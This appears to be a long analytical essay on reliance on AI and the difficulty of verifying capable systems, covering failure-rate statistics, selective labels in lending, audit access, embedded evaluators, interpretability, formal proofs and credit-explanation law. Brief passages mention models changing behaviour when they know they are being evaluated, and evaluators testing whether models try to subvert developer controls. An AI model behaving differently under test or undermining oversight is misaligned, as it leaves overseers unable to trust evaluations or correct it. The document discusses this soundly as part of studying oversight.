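A firm can also use AI without relying on it. It counts as a user even if its staff ask a chatbot for a draft and then rewrite every line. Bonney and colleagues find that 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, 66 percent of firms use it to assist with tasks, and only 2 percent report cutting jobs. Many of these firms could probably stop using AI without much trouble.

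Data on Claude Code come closer to measuring reliance because they record whether users let the agent act without approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users do this throughout about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Growing trust may be one reason, but experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, and the product improved during the study.

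### When reliance and value come apart

One objection to the premise is that capability on a test may not carry over to a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its general capability index. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The premise still holds if capability means performance on the job in question, but a buyer who judges by benchmark scores may use far too low an error rate in the decision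 rule.

Firms also buy AI to follow fashion or cut costs, whether or not it works well for them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a report that 95 percent of organisations had seen no return on their spending on generative AI. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 54 percent of workers said they had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. Spending on AI is a poor measure of reliance because staff may not use what their firm buys.

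People also rely heavily on systems that perform worse than they do, and this can be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task unaided, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's illustrative setting, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. Under the paper's formulas, a worker who cannot spot AI errors still gains by delegating if doing the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort, on a scale that runs up to 5. The employer would always prefer that worker to do the task, because the employer loses more from a failure and the worker bears most of the effort. Managers can also impose reliance, as UnitedHealth's did with nH Predict.

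People can also be wrong about whether a system helps them. In a randomised experiment by the research organisation METR, which Qi and Wang describe, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, yet afterwards still believed AI had saved them time. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the programmers' mistaken belief shows that people can badly misjudge a tool's effect even after using it.

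Better AI can make such misjudgements more harmful. In Qi and Wang's model, a worker divides limited effort among projects according to how capable the AI seems. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, a better AI worsens those results within a certain range, because the worker withdraws more effort than the AI replaces. Consistent with this, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. According to a summary from the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who put in more time and effort.

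Overrating a system also appears to save time at first. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who underrates the system by the same factor loses only seven minutes.

Perceived value drives reliance. Greater capability usually raises it, but so can a low price, a rival's use of the system, or a run of unnoticed errors. An office that has stopped checking a system's output sees the hours it saves every week but learns of errors late, if at all, so its opinion of the system can stay high long after the system gets worse.

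## Whether more capable systems are harder to check

The second premise of the paradox is that greater capability makes a system harder to verify or audit, even for people who want to do it. This is a stronger claim than saying that an office stops reviewing because it is no longer worthwhile, since that office could start again. Several difficulties could make the premise true, but only some of them grow with capability.

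### Counting failures that almost never happen

Lijo's figure of about 180 clean cases for the office comes from a general rule. Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, and a tester runs $n$ independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tester cannot yet rule out with 95 percent confidence:

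$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that a system fails less than once in 100 cases. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

Whether a better system is harder to verify depends on the standard it must meet. If the standard stays at a failure rate of 1 in 100, a better system is easier to verify. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 97 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, while one that fails once in 100 has only a 5 percent chance. Verification gets harder when people raise the standard as the system improves. They have reason to raise it if they use the system for more cases or more serious ones. Over a million cases a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means 10,000 failures.

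The test cases also have to include the kind of error being measured. How often a reader misses cancer can be measured only on scans of women who have it, and only a few hundred women in the Stockholm screening trial did. Even a reader that found all of 260 cancers would have shown only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 87.

The count also restarts after each update. At roughly 60,000 women a year, Sankt Göran would need six months to collect 30,000 cases, even if it could verify each result immediately. If the vendor updated the software twice a year, the evidence would be out of date as soon as the hospital finished collecting it.

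Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with the test they built at Google for *Humanity's First Exam*. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their questions, but by the time they ran the evaluation, Google had retired that model and was sending its traffic to a successor. Of the 18 models they evaluated, 16 came out after they had finished collecting questions in July 2026.

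### Average and consistent performance

Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues report ordinary accuracy on a single try, but their main measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen times in all. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six on variant $j$, a family's score is

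$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Under this strict measure, a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right scores one third for that family.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the measure of consistency across sixteen answers. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency (63.0 percent against 92.4 percent). Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that much of this widening is arithmetic, since small error rates compound over sixteen answers. Errors compound in the same way when a firm runs a model through a long chain of steps without checking any of them.

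If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent would give it a consistency score of about 70 percent. Its actual score was far higher because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. Asking one question 30,000 times is therefore not equivalent to running 30,000 independent trials.

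Trying a similar question may not reveal a failure either. Among the twelve best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the question families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one of those three would have seen no errors.

GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent on the same measure and its successor 92.4, while the weakest model in the study scored 18.6, so these results don't show that better models are less consistent. The scores are a poor guide to everyday failure rates, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But the exam does show that a model with a high average score can still have persistent faults in particular areas. As models improve, they have fewer such faults, and a tester has to try more questions to find each one.

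### When nobody learns the right answer

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve 600 loan applicants and reject 400. Two years later, 570 of the borrowers have repaid and 30 have defaulted. The lender knows that 5 percent of its approvals were mistakes, but it can't calculate the same figure for its rejections because those applicants never received a loan. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

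The model made the right decision for 970 of the 1,000 people if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, but for only 570 if all of them would have repaid. The lender cannot tell from its records where the model's accuracy falls between 57 and 97 percent.

Suppose a vendor offers a better model. It would also approve 600 of these applicants, but only 500 of them are people the lender has already approved. The lender has repayment records for the 100 borrowers the new model would reject, so it can check whether they were bad risks. It has no records for the 100 people the new model would add, although they may be the main reason to buy the model.

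The lender could fill part of the gap by lending to a random 40 of the 400 people it would normally reject. If ten defaulted, it could estimate that 25 percent of the rejected group would default, with a margin of error from about 13 to 41 percent. Between 235 and 350 of the 400 rejections would then have been mistakes, meaning the applicant would have repaid. The experiment costs money, and lenders may not want to make loans that their own model would reject.

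A crude scorecard would leave the same gap in the evidence as an advanced model, so capability does not cause the problem. But reliance can make it worse. If a bank has a dozen loan officers, the lenient ones approve some applicants the strict ones would reject, and the bank learns whether those borrowers repay. Once one model with one cut-off replaces the officers, the bank loses that evidence.

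For other tasks, no experiment would supply an answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that earlier research on overreliance mostly studied fields where people could judge outputs against established standards. People now also ask language models about life choices, creative decisions and ethical questions, where it is harder to say that an answer was wrong. Greater capability contributes to this difficulty because few people would have asked a weaker system such questions.

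### Errors that look like good work

A third difficulty is that a system may do work its reviewer could not do. The plausible errors Rathkopf described can fool even people with the skill to check for them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases, though a search of a legal database would have exposed the error. A subtle mistake in an unfamiliar argument is much harder to catch, because the reviewer may have to reconstruct the argument to find it.

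Even experts who write the questions themselves can get the answers wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert-level knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved those problems correctly would have been marked wrong. Once models are about as accurate as the answer key, either could be wrong when they differ.

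Answer keys for easy questions take a lot of work too. Human testers confirmed that 251 of Kelly and colleagues' question families were easy enough, but the researchers then threw out 115 of them because of ambiguous wording or pictures, inaccurate answers, variants that changed the task, or problems with the automatic grading.

Reviewers may also look for mistakes in the wrong places. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A reviewer who concentrates on the parts that look difficult may therefore miss the most likely errors. However, about 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and a person who knew to look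 could often have caught the mistake within a minute or so.

The errors were often small, and in 40 percent of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of their failed cases, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. Kelly and colleagues did not label the tone of correct answers, so a user cannot tell from these figures whether a doubtful answer is more likely to be wrong.

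Even when an answer is easy to score, a system's behaviour under test may not predict its behaviour in use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that models can change their behaviour when they are aware of being evaluated.

### What auditors are allowed to see

How much an auditor can find out depends partly on what the system's owner lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main levels of access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading AI systems could usually do little more than send in questions and read the answers.

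| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Error counts and searches for harmful outputs |
| White-box | The model's internal numbers, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, tests for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, records of use and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, and aiming new tests where the old ones were weak |

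Auditors may also get partial access to a model's internals, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. They object to purely black-box audits because a system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who sees a harmless answer cannot tell whether the model produced it or a separate filter blocked a harmful one. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

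*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box access. Black-box results come from the system itself and match how it would behave in practice, whereas a document only describes it. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access and works on any kind of model. The paper treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it is not enough.

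More capable systems are not necessarily harder to check, because some auditing methods work on any kind of model. An auditor who only scores outputs does the same work whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Internal complexity matters more when the auditor wants to know why a failure happened or where to look for the next one. A post-hoc explanation may help with that, but it can mislead an auditor as well as an applicant.

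The organisation that has to justify a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank must answer to a rejected applicant and a hospital to a misdiagnosed patient, but both may have bought their system from a vendor. The vendor has the training data, internal test results and history of changes, and may treat them all as trade secrets. The bank or hospital has outcomes only for its own cases, which may be too few to reveal a rare fault. The vendor could pool cases from many customers but may never learn how they turned out. Even if the law requires an audit, as New York City's does for automated hiring tools, the auditor needs evidence that is split among several organisations.

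Owners can also withdraw access. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) examined the data that social media companies let researchers collect automatically between 2018 and 2024. X ended free access in 2023 and began charging up to $5,000 a month, Reddit introduced fees the same year, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. All four platforms that Burnat and Davidson studied in depth, including TikTok, still gave commercial partners extensive access.

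Burnat and Davidson match each restriction to an AI product that the same company launched within six months, and conclude that platforms restrict oversight as they rely more on AI. The timing is weak evidence for that because these companies often launch AI products, and one of the listed events is X opening a programme for academics in 2021. Privacy concerns after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, or a wish to charge for data, could explain many of the restrictions. The commercial access does show that the companies could have shared more with researchers and chose not to.

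### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to give some outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, the non-profit research organisation that ran the experiment with programmers. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

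OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research will examine whether models misbehave during training and internal use. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests, and the company Goodfire will study how its models work internally. The published terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
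|---|---|---|---|
| People and period | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

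The terms of METR's access at Anthropic are known partly from press reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the working arrangements and the redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto publication. Earlier terms allowed it to. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and needed its permission to publish, which it gave without redactions.

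Two METR reports from November show what closer access can reveal. In August, Anthropic published a report on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the increase as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

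METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report and other internal data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers can therefore see how much the conclusions depend on the redacted evidence, but they cannot check that evidence.

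OpenAI's programme has drawn sharper criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to what he promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

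Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

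The terms offer some protection against a misleading report. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions and say when OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce takes no payment for the work, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

An audit also needs a standard to measure the system against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Parts of the new programmes come closer to what she asks for. METR could compare Anthropic's models with a threshold the company had set in advance, and Apollo will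 test four stated claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.

Selected outsiders can now see much more than the auditors whom Casper and colleagues described in 2024, although the models are far more capable. The companies chose to withhold this access earlier, and greater capability did not force them to. If anything, more capable models gave them a reason to let evaluators in.

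### Reading a model's internals

Access to a model's internal numbers is useful only to someone who can interpret them. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to something people recognise, such as the ragged edge of a tumour. They can test the match by altering a pattern and seeing whether the output changes as expected. If it does, they have evidence about the calculation itself, which they could not get by questioning the model from outside.

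By November 2026, this research had become part of model training at OpenAI, where Goodfire's researchers will use their tools to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

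It is easier to find a fault with these methods than to show that none remains. A researcher who finds the pattern behind a known error can help engineers correct it. A researcher certifying the whole model would have to know which of its many patterns matter and how they combine in untested situations. It is still unsettled whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable at all, and this is one of the four claims Apollo plans to test. For now, interpretability can help evaluators decide what to test, but it cannot replace testing.

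### Proofs that a small program can check

In mathematics, greater capability can make results easier to verify. Kelly and colleagues list two recent achievements by AI models. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formal version, in the language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

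Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Someone states a theorem in Lean, and a person or an AI then supplies a proof, which may be far too long for anyone to read. A small part of the software, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to examine, and other programmers have written independent versions to check it against.

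If the kernel accepts a proof, it does not matter whether an unreliable AI or a careful mathematician wrote it. The 3/n rule does not apply, because the kernel has checked this particular result and nobody has to infer its correctness from the AI's past record. Old proofs remain valid when the vendor updates the AI.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and a carelessly written formula can be true for a reason its writer did not expect. But the statement and the definitions behind it are usually much shorter than the proof, so a mathematician who could never work through the proof may still be able to read them.

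Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a precise specification, for instance that a sorting program always returns the items it was given in the right order. The method works only if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. A lender cannot do this for the claim that an applicant will repay, nor can a hospital for the claim that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, because only evidence from the world can settle such claims.

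### AI that checks AI

For work without a formal standard, an institution can have one AI system check another, which could greatly reduce the number of trials a tester needs. Showing that a system errs in under 1 percent of cases takes about 300 trials without an error. If a second system catches all of 300 planted errors, the tester has shown that it misses under 1 percent of such errors. If it is no more likely to miss real errors than planted ones, the two systems together let through fewer than 1 error in 10,000 cases. Showing this takes about 600 trials, compared with 30,000 for testing the pair directly.

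That assumption is the weak point because the checker may share the system's blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warned. Suppose a system errs in 1 percent of cases and its checker catches 90 percent of those errors, leaving one error per 1,000 cases. If the checker cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90 percent of the rest, 5.5 errors remain per 1,000 cases.

Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies share some blind spots. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants produced 11 failures combined. Across the families in which at least three models failed, the most-failed variant accounted for an average of 61 percent of the failures, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant in the family. Buying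 the checker from a different vendor therefore helps less than it appears to.

The exam itself relied on AI checking. One model graded the answers against a key, and a second, from another company, rechecked the answers marked wrong and judged only about 3 percent potentially correct or defensible. This is good evidence that the grader seldom marked correct answers wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the grader accepted wrong answers. Two AI judges also classified the causes of 1,492 failures and agreed in 84 percent of cases. People spot-checked the labels but did not formally validate them, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

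AI checking works best when people can score the checker on cases with known answers, using planted errors that resemble real ones. It could then keep pace with growing AI capability far better than human review, because each check costs so little. It is least useful for work that nobody can score, since the institution would then have to trust the checker as well as the system being checked.

### Where the premise holds

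A more capable system is seldom harder to check on the same task to the same standard. Greater capability doesn't make checking harder when a task has a quick and reliable test, as with a theorem stated in Lean or a protein whose structure a laboratory can determine. The same is true of many routine jobs in which people soon learn the right answer and can tolerate an occasional mistake.

The premise that more capable systems are harder to check holds for tasks where people demand a failure rate too low to measure before the next update, such as screening a large population without a second reader. It also holds for open-ended expert work, including research strategy, legal argument and policy advice, when the reviewer cannot judge the reasoning and no later event clearly settles who was right. The same is true of predicting how an advanced model will behave in situations that nobody can safely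 stage. People give AI such work because it has become more capable, so as AI improves, they rely on it more for tasks that are harder to check.

The premise that more capable systems are harder to check fits decisions about loans, jobs and bail less well. Outcomes are missing in these cases because the decision prevents them. For example, a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan, and this would be just as true if a simple points formula had made the decision. Greater capability makes checking harder indirectly, by leading institutions to drop the varied human decisions that used to supply some of the missing evidence.

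## Credit: lenders that must give reasons

Lenders in the United States must give applicants reasons for refusing them a loan, and European law gives many applicants a similar right. The American rule dates from the 1970s, when lenders could read their reasons off a short list of points. Lenders now often use models whose calculations nobody can follow, so credit is a good test of whether a capable system has to be opaque.

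### From an application to a decision

A credit model starts with facts about an applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and the age of the oldest account. In a traditional scorecard, each fact earns a fixed number of points. Many newer models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions. During training on past loans, each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The same missed payment can count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on the other facts. Weighing facts together in this way can make the model more accurate, but it makes the model hard to follow.

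The model turns its total, $z$, into a probability of default, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the lender earns $g$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $\ell$ on one that defaults, lending is profitable on average when

$$(1-p)g > p\ell \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

A lender that earns \$600 on a good loan and loses \$5,400 on a bad one should refuse anyone whose risk of default is 10 percent or more. If it makes 10,000 loans and 5 percent default, it earns \$3 million. A better model that chose 10,000 borrowers with a default rate of 4 percent would raise this to \$3.6 million. Because a drop of one percentage point in the default rate raises profit by a fifth, lenders will pay for small gains in accuracy.

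### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. A notice can be short, since more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But the lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

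The CFPB applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender basing credit decisions on complex algorithms must give the same reasons even if it does not understand its own model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

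Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of the 67 documents and explained that the CFPB's policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Lenders have lost an official reading of how the law applies to complex models, but they must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complexity.

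A later change may matter more for checking opaque models. The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, to remove the "effects test", according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately excluded a protected group, even if the lender had not intended this. Comparing outcomes between groups requires only the lending results, so it is possible even when the model is opaque, but the amendment removes a legal reason to do it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association have challenged the amendment in court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

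The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes.

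### Calculating reasons after a refusal

A lender that uses hundreds of trees has no list of points to read from, so it often relies on a post-hoc explanation. A common method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. For a loan, the members are the facts about the applicant. The winnings are the gap between the applicant's estimated risk and that of a reference applicant, called the baseline. The share of fact $i$ is

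$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts. The term $v(S)$ is the model's estimate for someone who has the refused applicant's values for the facts in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model uses only two facts, the share of a card limit in use and the length of the credit history. An applicant uses 80 percent of her limit and has a one-year history. The model puts her risk at 20 percent, and the lender refuses her.

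The lender first compares her with its typical applicant, who uses 60 percent of the card limit, has a ten-year history and carries a risk of 8 percent. Changing the typical applicant's card use to hers raises the risk from 8 to 10 percent, and then changing the history raises it to 20. Changing the history first raises the risk from 8 to 16 percent, and then changing card use raises it to 20. Card use adds 2 or 4 percentage points depending on the order, which averages 3, while history adds 10 or 8, which averages 9.

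The lender could equally compare her with an applicant it only just approved. Such applicants tend to have short credit histories but small balances.

| | Baseline: typical applicant | Baseline: barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Card use and history | 60%, 10 years | 20%, 3 years |
| Baseline risk | 8% | 9% |
| Risk after changing only card use to hers | 10% | 17% |
| Risk after changing only history to hers | 16% | 11% |
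| Risk after changing both | 20% | 20% |
| Shapley value of card use | 3 points | **8.5 points** |
| Shapley value of history | **9 points** | 2.5 points |

The main reason for the refusal is now her card use instead of her short history, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different groups. For credit scoring, the CFPB commentary allows comparison either with all applicants or with those at or just above the pass mark. If a model used only two facts, the notice would probably list both. A real model may use dozens, so the choice of comparison group can determine which four the applicant sees.

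She also cannot work out from the values how to get a loan. If she cut her card use to 20 percent, her risk would fall to 11 percent and the lender would still refuse her. She would also have to wait until she had a three-year history, which would bring her risk down to 9 percent.

A scorecard also needs a baseline, so this ambiguity is not limited to opaque models. But anyone with the points table can see what every change would do, while an applicant facing an opaque model depends on the lender to run the comparison. No choice of baseline shows whether 20 percent was a good estimate, because the two values add up to the gap between the estimate for her and the estimate for the baseline whether or not she would have repaid. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who make this point about the most popular explanation methods.

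### What European lenders and scoring agencies owe

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

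It was unclear who owed this information when one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. A lender refused a loan to a German woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only its customers made decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information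 to give one. The ruling therefore addresses the problem of evidence split between a vendor and its customer. It did not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

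The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if these were complex, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That would help the applicant in the worked example more than a ranking of reasons, because she would learn that she needed both a lower balance and a longer history.

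Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An expert in the case had wanted CK to receive other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check whether the explanation was true. Under the ruling, a judge or regulator may see such evidence even if CK is denied access to it.

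The European right is stronger than the American one in some respects, but it covers fewer decisions because it applies only to automated ones. An American lender owes reasons even when a loan officer decides by hand. A European lender may fall outside Article 22 if it gives real weight to evidence other than the score, but having an employee merely approve the score [does little to exempt the lender](#).

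### How banks must validate their models

The reasons a lender gives an applicant concern one decision, but bank supervisors care more about whether a model works across thousands of loans, because bad models can cause large losses. American supervisors set out their expectations in 2011 and replaced them on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies.

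The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts: the bank examines whether the model's design and data make sense, compares its predictions with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or method, but it should still learn broadly how the model works and test its results. Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most useful part for an opaque model, but because of selective labels, the bank can do this only for loans it made.

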